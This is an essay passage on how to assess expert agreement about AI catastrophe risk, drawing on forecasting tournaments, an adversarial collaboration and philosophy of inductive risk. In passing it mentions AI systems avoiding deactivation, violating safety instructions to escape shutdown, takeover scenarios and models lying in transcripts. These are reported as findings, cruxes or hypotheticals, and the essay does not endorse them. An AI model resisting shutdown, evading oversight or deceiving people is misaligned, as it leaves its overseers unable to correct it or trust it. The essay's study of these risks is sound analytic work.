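*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that confirmation bias may explain why participants' views did not converge. People who weigh evidence carefully should have moved towards each other, but people who look for evidence that confirms their views might not, especially on questions so distant that they will never be proved wrong. Consistent with this, participants who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

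The format may be partly to blame. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" whose feedback often took more than a week. Karger saw some exchanges make no progress. An expert would write that he was basing his forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The superforecaster had a point, since ten experts who take their estimate from Ord provide about as much evidence as Ord alone.

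The two communities did agree on some other questions. Both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Researchers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups could start from the same record. Both also gave AI the largest share when they divided a hypothetical extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. An assessor could accurately report high agreement between the communities that AI deserves more attention at the margin, but low agreement on how likely it is to kill everyone.

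### What the first results settled

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

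Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this result and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The experts' better record on AI does not establish that they are more reliable on extinction. They did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts expected faster technological change in both areas, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen. This may be a coincidence, since they were mostly different experts. The institute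 also found correlations close to zero between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk.

These results are some of the only available evidence on whether the two communities make independent errors, and they suggest that the errors are correlated. Both groups erred in the same direction on AI progress, hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The institute singled out these cases because they were surprising, so they probably exaggerate the overlap. Still, the correlation between the groups' errors is unlikely to be zero, so if the groups had agreed about extinction, their agreement would have been weaker evidence than the calculation for two unrelated communities implies.

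More questions will resolve in 2030. The institute has also announced a panel that will repeatedly collect experts' predictions about AI progress, which should give an assessor many more errors to compare.

### Where the boundaries lie

Superforecasters and experts are convenient groups for a tournament, but they may not be the communities whose agreement matters. An assessor needs evidence of where researchers actually divide.

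One way to study the divide between research communities is to look at who works with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) applies this method to AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that mostly studies harms from existing systems, such as discrimination. It maps authors as points in a network and links those who have written papers together, placing frequent co-authors closer to each other. A second network links papers that share authors. Researchers can use such maps to calculate how strongly people favour collaborators from their own field and how well the two fields connect.

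The study uses co-authorship rather than citations because citations are ambiguous. A researcher may cite a paper to build on it, to attack it or out of politeness, whereas co-authors have at least engaged with each other's work. Co-authorship also helps estimate r, since people who write together read the same material and discuss the same problems. An assessor can also map co-authorship without asking anyone's opinion about catastrophe.

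But the divide between safety and ethics researchers may not match the divide between high and low estimates of catastrophe. Two safety researchers who never collaborate may both put the risk at 25%, and an ethics researcher may avoid the subject because she finds other harms more urgent. Engineers who think the question is silly may not appear on the map. The method is also unreliable for people who publish little. *Mind the Gap!* filters its data partly because the results would otherwise depend on how many authors in each field appear on only one paper.

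Experts could also be divided into communities by job. In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.86 on the five-point scale, academics 3.18 and people in industry 2.93 when asked whether AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The averages on whether existing methods can produce AGI were 3.57, 2.40 and 2.29. Academics and industry staff gave similar answers to both questions, so treating them as separate communities would add little diversity. All three groups averaged between 3.35 and 3.71 on whether advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation. The survey had only about seven safety researchers, so the numbers are shaky, but they suggest that whether experts divide by job can depend on the claim.

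Superforecasters qualify by forecasting accurately, but they are also a social community. Hadshar describes them as a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. This probably helped them in the reciprocal scoring, where they beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers.

### How the choice of communities can rig the result

The choice of which communities to compare can largely determine the agreement rating. Academics and industry staff roughly agree about AI catastrophe, but attendees of the Summit on Existential Security differ widely from superforecasters.

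The number of communities also affects the rating. Suppose an assessor rates agreement as high only if every community accepts a finding, and each community independently has a 10% chance of rejecting a sound finding. A sound finding would then get the high rating 81% of the time with two communities but only 53% of the time with six. Someone who wants to block a finding could therefore keep asking for broader representation until a community objects.

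Requiring every community to agree lets a fringe veto a finding of agreement. Climate assessments would have this problem immediately if the few researchers who reject human-caused warming counted as a community of equal standing. The simplest protection is to drop the unanimity requirement and publish each community's size, median and range, so that readers can decide how much a small group's objection should count. Clancy did something similar in his study of whether society should want faster scientific progress. He ran his model separately with the superforecasters' and the experts' forecasts, and showed that the answer could depend on which he used. Karger recommends this approach to people who use the tournament's numbers. If both groups' forecasts lead to the same decision, people can make it without settling which group is right.

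An assessor could also require that members of at least one rival community regard a group's work as competent. This would exclude most cranks, but it would also favour established fields. AI safety might well have failed this test twenty years ago.

Many people belong to more than one community. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters reported having attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. A person with a doctorate in machine learning, a job in safety and a good forecasting record could fit three groups. Giving her a third of a vote in each would count her only once, but it would make the groups less distinct. It's probably better to assign her to one group by a fixed rule, then repeat the analysis without the people who fit several. If the gap between the medians changes a lot, the result depended on a few people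 with mixed backgrounds. Their views are worth analyzing separately anyway, because they have heard both communities' arguments as members.

Self-selection is a harder problem. If people join a community because of what they believe about catastrophe, the communities will disagree by construction. The clearest example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, for which organizers deliberately recruited eleven sceptics and eleven concerned people because they disagreed. That is a sensible way to study the reasons for a dispute, but not to measure how divided experts are. Drawing one group from each end of the AI Impacts answers would likewise produce two opposing camps, even though the distribution has a single peak.

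The persuasion tournament selected its experts more carefully. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked volunteers about their views on existential risk, but two analysts sorted the expert applicants by publications and work history. Belief still affected who took part. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. These absences would raise the superforecasters' median and lower the experts', so the true gap between the communities may be wider than the tournament found.

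### Entry rules

The best available answer to these problems is for the assessor to publish the list of communities and their membership rules before she collects any opinions, so that she can't redraw a boundary after seeing which one gives the result she wants. The rules should use characteristics that people could have whatever their views about catastrophe.

*Training* is the easiest criterion to check. Most people choose a degree subject before they have thought much about AI risk, so grouping respondents by degree, for example into computer scientists, economists and security specialists, involves little selection by belief. A recent job in AI safety is a much worse criterion, because people often take one out of concern about catastrophe. But degrees are coarse, since two computer scientists may have less in common than one of them has with an economist.

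Differences in *method* are closer to what makes experts' errors independent. An assessor could distinguish people who run experiments on AI systems, people who reason from theory, and people who forecast from historical frequencies. She would have to read some of their work to classify them, and many researchers mix methods.

A track record can show that a group deserves a hearing, but it matters which questions the record covers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking how well different kinds of forecaster do on near-term questions. It reviews Jacob Steinhardt's experiment on predicting AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters recruited through one forecasting company underestimated progress by the widest margin, while the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was among the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers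 had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low, so a good record in geopolitics evidently doesn't guarantee a good record in AI.

Selecting forecasters by short-range accuracy has the advantage that it changes the result little, because accuracy was unrelated to people's risk estimates in the tournament. Selecting them by reciprocal score, which measures how well they predict their colleagues' forecasts, would lower both groups' estimates and cut the ratio between them from 8 to about 3. Among the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI specialists, compared with 0.38% and 3% for all members of those groups. However, only five specialists were in that top fifth, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting colleagues carries over to predicting events as far off as 2100.

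A workable compromise is to group people by training and use their short-range accuracy on AI questions to decide who is included. The assessor should then repeat the calculation with communities grouped by method. If the rating stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on how she defined the communities.

### The value of leaving disagreements alone

Some critics of consensus will object that an institution that rewards agreement between communities tends to discourage useful dissent, because a holdout community is under pressure to give way so that everyone else can have a "high" rating. A field often benefits when groups keep pursuing different ideas, since nobody knows in advance which will work. In the 2022 tournament, for example, both communities thought that an AI gold medal in mathematics by 2025 was very unlikely, so an assessor could have reported high agreement. That forecast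 was wrong, and anyone who disagreed with it would have been more useful to a government than the consensus was.

This objection is persuasive against requiring consensus but much less so against measuring it, because an assessor can report that two communities disagree without asking either to change its mind. Dissent also isn't automatically valuable. A company might fund a dissenting community to delay regulation, and an assessor who valued disagreement for its own sake would have no reason to exclude that community.

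The objection does affect when to take the measurement. Discussion gives people new information, but it also makes their errors more alike. In the earlier example, two communities of 25, with errors unrelated between the communities, were worth about 3.8 independent opinions. If months of contact raised the correlation between the communities' errors to 0.4 without making anyone more accurate, the same 50 people would be worth about 2.2, though they would appear to agree more. An assessor should therefore base the rating on estimates the communities give before they meet, and use the meeting to find out why they differ.

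## Telling disputes over definitions from disputes over evidence

When rival communities meet to find out why their estimates differ, they should first check that they are estimating the same thing. Suppose two experts both see a 2% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 18% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems. A survey asks both for the probability of "AI catastrophe". One counts only extinction and answers 2%, while the other also counts permanent loss of control and answers 20%.

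An assessor who saw only these answers would rate agreement as low, and might go looking for evidence that one expert had and the other lacked. She wouldn't find any, because their forecasts are identical. The two answers differ by a factor of ten, which is more than the factor of eight between superforecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 tournament. (The tournament gave everyone the same definition of extinction, so its gap can't have arisen this way.)

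Loose wording can also hide a real disagreement. Suppose a third expert puts extinction at 20% and survival under AI control at 0%. He and the second expert would both answer 20%, so the assessor would rate their agreement as high, even though he thinks extinction is ten times as likely as she does.

A *definitional dispute* is a disagreement that disappears or shrinks once both sides use a key term in the same sense. A *dispute over evidence* remains even then, because the parties know different things or draw different conclusions from the same facts. Clearer wording can quickly end a definitional dispute, but a dispute over evidence may take years of research to resolve. Most disagreements about AI catastrophe probably contain some of each, so the assessor needs to know how much of the disagreement each accounts for.

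### Barring the word

*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) gives a method for identifying disputes that arise only because people mean different things by a word. The parties stop using the contested term and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, where resolving that disagreement would resolve at least part of the original dispute. If they find one, they disagree about more than words. Otherwise the dispute is probably verbal, though people who give up too many words may be unable to express a real difference.

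If the first two experts stopped using the word "catastrophe", they could instead estimate the probability of more specific claims. Both give 2% to "AI will cause every human to die by 2100" and 18% to "people will survive but permanently lose control to AI systems", so their dispute is only about the definition of "catastrophe". The third expert would disagree with them about the probability of the first claim, so his dispute with them is about evidence.

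One round of rewording may not be enough, because the new wording can be as vague as the original. "Lose control" might mean that AI systems make most of the important decisions with the public's consent, or that nobody can switch them off. If the experts start to disagree about the reworded sentence, they should bar "control" too and try again.

Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. That is good advice for the two experts answering a survey. But some arguments over words are about which meaning people should use, and Chalmers accepts in *Verbal Disputes* that this can be a serious practical question.

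Suppose a treaty obliges governments to pause the training of new AI systems whenever the estimated chance of "AI catastrophe" exceeds 10%. The same forecasts could trigger a pause if the treaty counts loss of control as a catastrophe, but not if it counts only extinction. Two experts who agree on the forecasts would then have a good reason to argue about the definition, because it determines which outcomes trigger a pause. Which outcomes should do so depends partly on how bad loss of control would be, and no experiment on AI systems can settle that. An assessor should report this argument, but not as disagreement about what the evidence shows.

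### Terms that move AI estimates

Some of the best evidence on how wording affects estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of sceptics and people concerned about AI. The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the full account, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) is the journal version.

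Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. They counted extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Even with this much detail, people changed their answers when they reread the question. One sceptic went from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly after realizing that a collapse leading to extinction after 2100 would count. The sceptic then came down to 0.2% after working out that such a small economy implied the death of at least 85% of the population.

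The collaboration's definition leaves out disempowerment, which the AI Impacts questions include, so permanent AI rule over eight billion well-fed people would not count. The most worried participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to an AI takeover that doesn't end in extinction, which they considered 10% likely. If the question had included permanent takeover, their forecast might well have stayed at 65%.

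Forecasters may differ over what counts as "caused by AI". Rosenberg and colleagues counted AI as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. One sceptic, whom they call Blake, thought this would probably include a terrorist using AI to help design a virus, or a nuclear war that came about because AI upset the balance of power. Answering a related question about the death of 60% of humanity, Blake found it hard to imagine such an event, short of an asteroid strike, without a major AI component. On that reading, a forecast of AI catastrophe comes close to a forecast of any catastrophe. Someone who counts only AI systems acting on their own would leave out much of what Blake includes.

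When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about these causes separately, a large disagreement remained. For extinction by 2100 through people deliberately using AI, the median estimate was 0.03% among sceptics and 0.5% in the concerned group. For extinction that an AI system intends, the medians were 0.02% and 12%. The main dispute is therefore about what AI systems will do on their own, and the phrase "caused by AI" obscures this because it covers both causes.

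Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. AI Impacts asked about machines that outperform people at every task. A system that does better research than the best scientists but can't repair a boiler would meet the first definition but not the second. Two researchers who both expect such a system in 2035 could therefore disagree about whether AGI will exist by then. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls even the broader term, artificial intelligence, "a moving target".

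Rosenberg and colleagues replaced the term "AGI" with a description, asking whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But when asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". People who argue about whether "AGI" will arrive this century may therefore agree about what future systems will be able to do, but disagree by four centuries about when AI will displace humans as that main force.

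The sceptics expected such a long delay because some important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag behind software. They also thought society might decide against using powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic put a 20.4% chance on powerful AI existing by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% in the concerned group. These are claims about the world, so this part of the disagreement is about evidence.

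Two experts with the same belief can give different risk estimates if they assume different time horizons. Suppose both think AI has a 0.03% chance of causing a catastrophe in every future year. The total risk is about 2% over the 74 years to 2100 and about 26% over 1,000 years, so a question without a date could elicit either number. In the AI Impacts survey, adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean only slightly, so most of those respondents either expected any catastrophe to come fairly soon or paid little attention to the date. The sceptics' answers in the collaboration depended much more on the date.

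### Eight weeks of argument

The organizers chose the sceptics from participants in the 2022 tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in fields the tournament covered. For the concerned group, the organizers looked for people who would probably answer above 10%. They started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several people in this group also had strong forecasting records.

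The project ran through April and May 2023. Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

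After the debate, the sceptics' median estimate had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the debate itself changed estimates even less than the medians suggest.

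Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side had. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer, and some participants still thought their opponents had misunderstood them. Differences in definition can't explain much of it either, because everyone answered the same detailed question. Blake's broad reading of "caused by AI" would, if anything, have narrowed the gap, since it gave a sceptic more ways for the event to happen.

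Changing the question had a larger effect than arguing about it. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a group of six bad outcomes: three kinds of extinction, a halving of the population, and two ways in which AI could push typical human well-being below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. (The median country scored about 5.7 at the time.)

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Ratio |
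|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 250 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 167 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

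Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that disagreement shrinks with a broader definition of harm and a longer horizon. A longer horizon reduces both the ratio between the groups' estimates and the gap in percentage points. Broadening the definition while keeping the date at 2100 cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6 but widens the gap from about 20 percentage points to 27, so whether it reduces disagreement depends on which measure the assessor uses.

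The similar totals for 1,000 years also hide a disagreement about timing. The concerned group put 35% on a bad outcome before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the 823 years after that. The sceptics put 7.6%, 12% and 20% on the same periods. (The sceptics' figures add up to nearly 40% rather than 30% because medians from separate questions needn't sum to the median for the whole period.) An assessor could accurately report fairly high agreement that AI has a substantial chance of doing severe harm within 1,000 years, but the groups still disagree widely about when the harm might come, which a government deciding what to do this decade needs to know.

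### What would change their minds

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that would either happen or not happen by 2030. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. Together with a person's overall estimate, these answers fix the risk if the event doesn't happen, because:

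overall risk = P(event) × risk if it happens + P(no event) × risk if it doesn't

Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

Some popular topics made no difference to the median participant in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 and compulsory government testing of AI systems before release. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Such a change would not move the median sceptic, and learning the answer would be expected to widen the gap for a typical pair by about 10%.

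The question expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. The question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

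Rosenberg and colleagues show how much METR's result could narrow the disagreement using the typical pair, Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If METR didn't find them, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Blake thought the finding was 15% likely and Yael 31.5%. Weighting the two possible gaps by a compromise probability of 22% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point less than before.

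Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap would shrink by 5.35%, to 21.5 points. Their percentage is slightly larger, apparently because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then applied the percentage to the gap in points. Either way, one of the best cruxes the participants found in two months would leave about 95% of this pair's disagreement in place.

Even the reduction of one point depends on whose forecast of the METR finding is right. Weighting by Yael's 31.5% leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points, while weighting by Blake's 15% reduces it to 20.9. People with consistent beliefs cannot expect their own estimates to change on average, so Blake expects the gap to narrow only because Blake expects Yael to be surprised.

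The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how much any crux can be expected to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate above 1%. Most of the expected change in estimates therefore has to come from concerned people becoming less worried when dangerous abilities don't appear.

### Splitting a gap into its parts

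Conditional forecasts can also show whether two people disagree because they expect different futures or because they expect different consequences in the same future. An assessor can test this by substituting one person's probability for an event into the other's forecast and recalculating the overall risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe an invented pair, Alice and Bob, whose crux is whether AI will cause extremely fast economic growth by 2030. By comparison, Blake and Yael's crux is the METR finding.

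| Person | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Bob | 44% | 90% | 0.7% | 40% |
| Blake | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.2% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |

If Alice adopted Bob's 44% probability of fast growth, her overall risk would be 0.44 × 90% + 0.56 × 0.1%, or 39.7%. That almost equals Bob's 40%, so they disagree about whether fast growth is coming but hardly at all about how dangerous it would be. An assessor who saw only their overall estimates of 1% and 40% would badly misjudge their disagreement. She should report high agreement on the danger of fast growth and refer them to an economist on whether to expect it.

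If Yael adopted Blake's 15%, Yael's overall risk would be 0.15 × 30.5% + 0.85 × 19.4%, or 21.1%. The gap would fall from 22.7 points to 20.9, a reduction of 8%. If Blake adopted Yael's 31.5% instead, Blake's risk would stay at about 0.2% and the gap would hardly change. Because the result depends on whose probability is replaced, the assessor should do the swap both ways and report the range. For this pair, different expectations about METR account for between almost none and 8% of the gap, and the rest comes from the different risks they assign within each scenario.

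Other pairs were more like Alice and Bob. One sceptic put the risk at 1.1%, and one concerned participant put it at 30%. They gave METR a 1% and a 55% chance, respectively, of finding dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the METR question would be expected to resolve 23% of their disagreement. Participants also differed within their groups. Some in the concerned group would become less worried if METR found dangerous abilities, because the finding would show that the tests worked or would prompt governments to act.

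The remaining disagreement seems to be about what counts as good evidence. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. They thought a long series of events would all have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct. The concerned group tended to start from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and thought a long series of events would all have to go right for humanity to survive. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but only because this principle leaves open which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

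### Limits of conditional forecasts

Disputes over definitions can recur within a scenario, because people may imagine different events when they read the same condition. In the collaboration, two members of the concerned group, Vincent and Stella, estimated the risk of existential catastrophe depending on whether the world economy grew by at least 15% in a single year by 2070. Vincent put the risk at 60% if it did and 14% if it didn't, while Stella put it at 1% and 20%. Vincent took such growth as a sign of very powerful AI. Stella had noticed that the detailed rules excluded production by AI outside human control, so she took it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. If Vincent had given that exclusion the same weight, their estimates might have been much closer.

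The METR question could cause similar trouble. It requires three abilities together, in real-world conditions or close simulations of them. Someone who remembers it as "will AI resist shutdown?" might think it was answered in July 2026, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that AI systems in laboratory settings had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

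Conditional forecasts can also be unstable. The concerned group considered a scenario in which AI causes two escalating disasters by 2030. Their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37% when they spent ten minutes on it and 17% when they spent about an hour. Rosenberg and colleagues found few outright contradictions and dropped only 13 of 647 sets of forecasts as incoherent or implausible, but forecasts can be consistent with one another without reflecting a settled view. An assessor should therefore give people time to think and ask for their reasons, which is how the difference between Vincent and Stella was discovered.

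A condition may also be evidence of something else. A forecaster might expect strict AI laws to reduce risk but still raise her estimate of the risk on hearing that they had passed, because governments would probably pass them only after something alarming happened. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated the condition this way, as a clue about the state of the world. These answers are suitable for splitting a disagreement into its parts, but not for judging whether a law would work.

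### From raw estimates to a rating

An assessor can combine these tools in four steps. Suppose she starts with the panel of twenty, split between 0.1% and 25% on the probability of "AI catastrophe".

She first fixes the wording by replacing the contested term with separate outcomes, each with a date and a rule for deciding whether AI caused it. She might use "AI causes human extinction by 2100" and "AI causes permanent loss of human control by 2100, with survivors". She would also have to define "control". A few panel members should explain the sentences back to her before anyone gives a number.

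She then asks everyone again, privately. Suppose the low half had counted only extinction, and now give 0.1% for extinction and 1.9% for loss of control. The high half had counted both, and now give 10% and 15%. The gap falls from 24.9 points to 9.9 on extinction alone, but is still 23 points on the two outcomes together (2% against 25%). How much of the original gap came from definitions therefore depends on which wording she adopts, so she should report both gaps.

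Next, she *conditions on scenarios* by asking how likely extinction would be if AI exceeded human cognitive performance in 95% of economically relevant domains by 2050, and how likely if it didn't. Suppose all twenty experts put the risk at practically zero if AI doesn't reach that level. The high half think it 80% likely that AI will, and put the risk at 12.5% if it does, which gives their overall estimate of 10%. The low half think it 10% likely and put the risk at 1%, which gives their 0.1%. If everyone used the panel's average probability of 45%, the two halves' overall estimates would be 5.6% and 0.45%. The gap would shrink from 9.9 points to about 5.2, so the other 4.7 points come from different expectations about AI progress.

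Finally, she *rates the disagreement that remains* one sentence at a time, because a government couldn't learn from a single rating of "low agreement" on "AI catastrophe" where the experts agree and where they differ. All twenty agree that the risk of extinction is below 1% if AI falls short of that level by 2050, so agreement on that sentence is high. They split evenly on whether the risk would be below 5% if AI reaches it. The probability of reaching it should have its own rating, because the panel is just as split on that (10% against 80%) and that is a real dispute about evidence.

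She should choose the scenarios, like the list of communities, before she sees any estimates, so that she can't keep dividing the question until the panel happens to agree.

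## Disputes over values

Two members of the panel of twenty put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, for the same reasons. One calls this a serious risk and the other doesn't. If the assessor asked them to rate the sentence "AI poses a serious risk of extinction", they would disagree, even though they have the same information.

Suppose both take "serious" to mean "worth paying to prevent", and a set of costly precautions would certainly prevent the extinction. The precautions are worth their price if

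p × L > C

where p is the probability of extinction, L is how bad it would be and C is the cost of the precautions. The first expert thinks extinction would be 100 times as bad as that cost, so she calls any risk above 1% serious. The second thinks it would be 20 times as bad, so he draws the line at 5%. (She may be counting all the generations that would never be born, while he counts only people now alive.)

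New research that moved both their estimates to 2% or 4% would not change this dispute. If it moved both estimates below 1% or above 5%, they would reach the same verdict but still disagree about how bad extinction is. More evidence can therefore make a value dispute irrelevant to a particular decision without resolving it.

### How sure is sure enough

Calling something "serious" openly involves a value judgement. Some philosophers think every scientific conclusion involves one, even those that sound purely factual. They argue from *inductive risk*, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

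Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Before the first atomic test, the Manhattan Project's scientists had to accept the hypothesis that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wanted to know what probability they required and why they didn't require a higher one.

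If wrongly accepting a hypothesis does harm a, and wrongly rejecting it does harm r, accepting it is the better choice only when its probability exceeds a/(a + r). If passing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a safe one, passing the drug is the better choice only if it is more than 99.9% likely to be safe. If shipping bad buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, the threshold for shipping them is 80%.

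An IPCC-style assessment contains many decisions that depend on values. An author who worries more about false alarms will want more evidence before giving an alarming finding "high confidence" than a colleague who worries more about complacency, even if they interpret the same studies the same way. The agreement rating has the same problem, because someone has to decide how many dissenters a finding can have before its agreement drops from high to medium.

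### Leaving the decision to others

The obvious reply is that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do about them. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) uses Rudner's own argument to conclude that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, then accepting hypotheses isn't a scientist's job.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor might consider the probability too low to inoculate a child, while a vet might consider it high enough to inoculate a pet monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. If she reports the probability instead, each can weigh the consequences for their own patient.

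Reporting a probability suits AI catastrophe rather well, because a finance ministry, an AI company and a worried parent face different decisions. An assessor who reports "3%" lets each of them apply their own threshold for action.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this among the greatest difficulties for his own view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. His answer is a little too simple, because someone still has to decide when to stop checking the estimate and publish it, and an extra month of checking is more worthwhile if an error could be disastrous. But the value judgement behind "3%" is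 usually smaller than the one behind "serious", because it only affects how carefully the expert works, not what she concludes from the result.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes the stronger objection that scientists take inductive risks when they choose methods, sort data and interpret results, long before they have a probability to report. The people who use the final probability never see most of those choices.

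Douglas's best example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They fed dioxin to rats for two years and examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. Pathologists re-examined the female rats' slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The slides were the same each time, but the tumour counts differed. In 1990, the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify some of the growths, so they voted, and their article described agreement among four of the seven as "consensus". Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin after the new count.

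A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless will produce few false positives (apparent dangers that aren't real) but more false negatives (real dangers that she misses). Classing every doubtful growth as cancerous does the reverse. The first policy risks people's health and the second risks needless costs to industry, so a reasoned choice between them requires weighing those harms. Blinding the pathologists to which rats received which dose can stop them from seeing what they want to see, but it couldn't fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers in other ways.

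AI researchers make similar decisions when they sort transcripts. Suppose a team reads 200 conversations with a model and finds 10 clear lies and 20 statements that could be either lies or honest mistakes. The model's rate of deception is 5% if the team leaves out the doubtful cases and 15% if it includes them. An expert who uses the 5% figure in her estimate of the chance of catastrophe unknowingly adopts the team's view that counting an honest mistake as a lie is worse than missing a lie.

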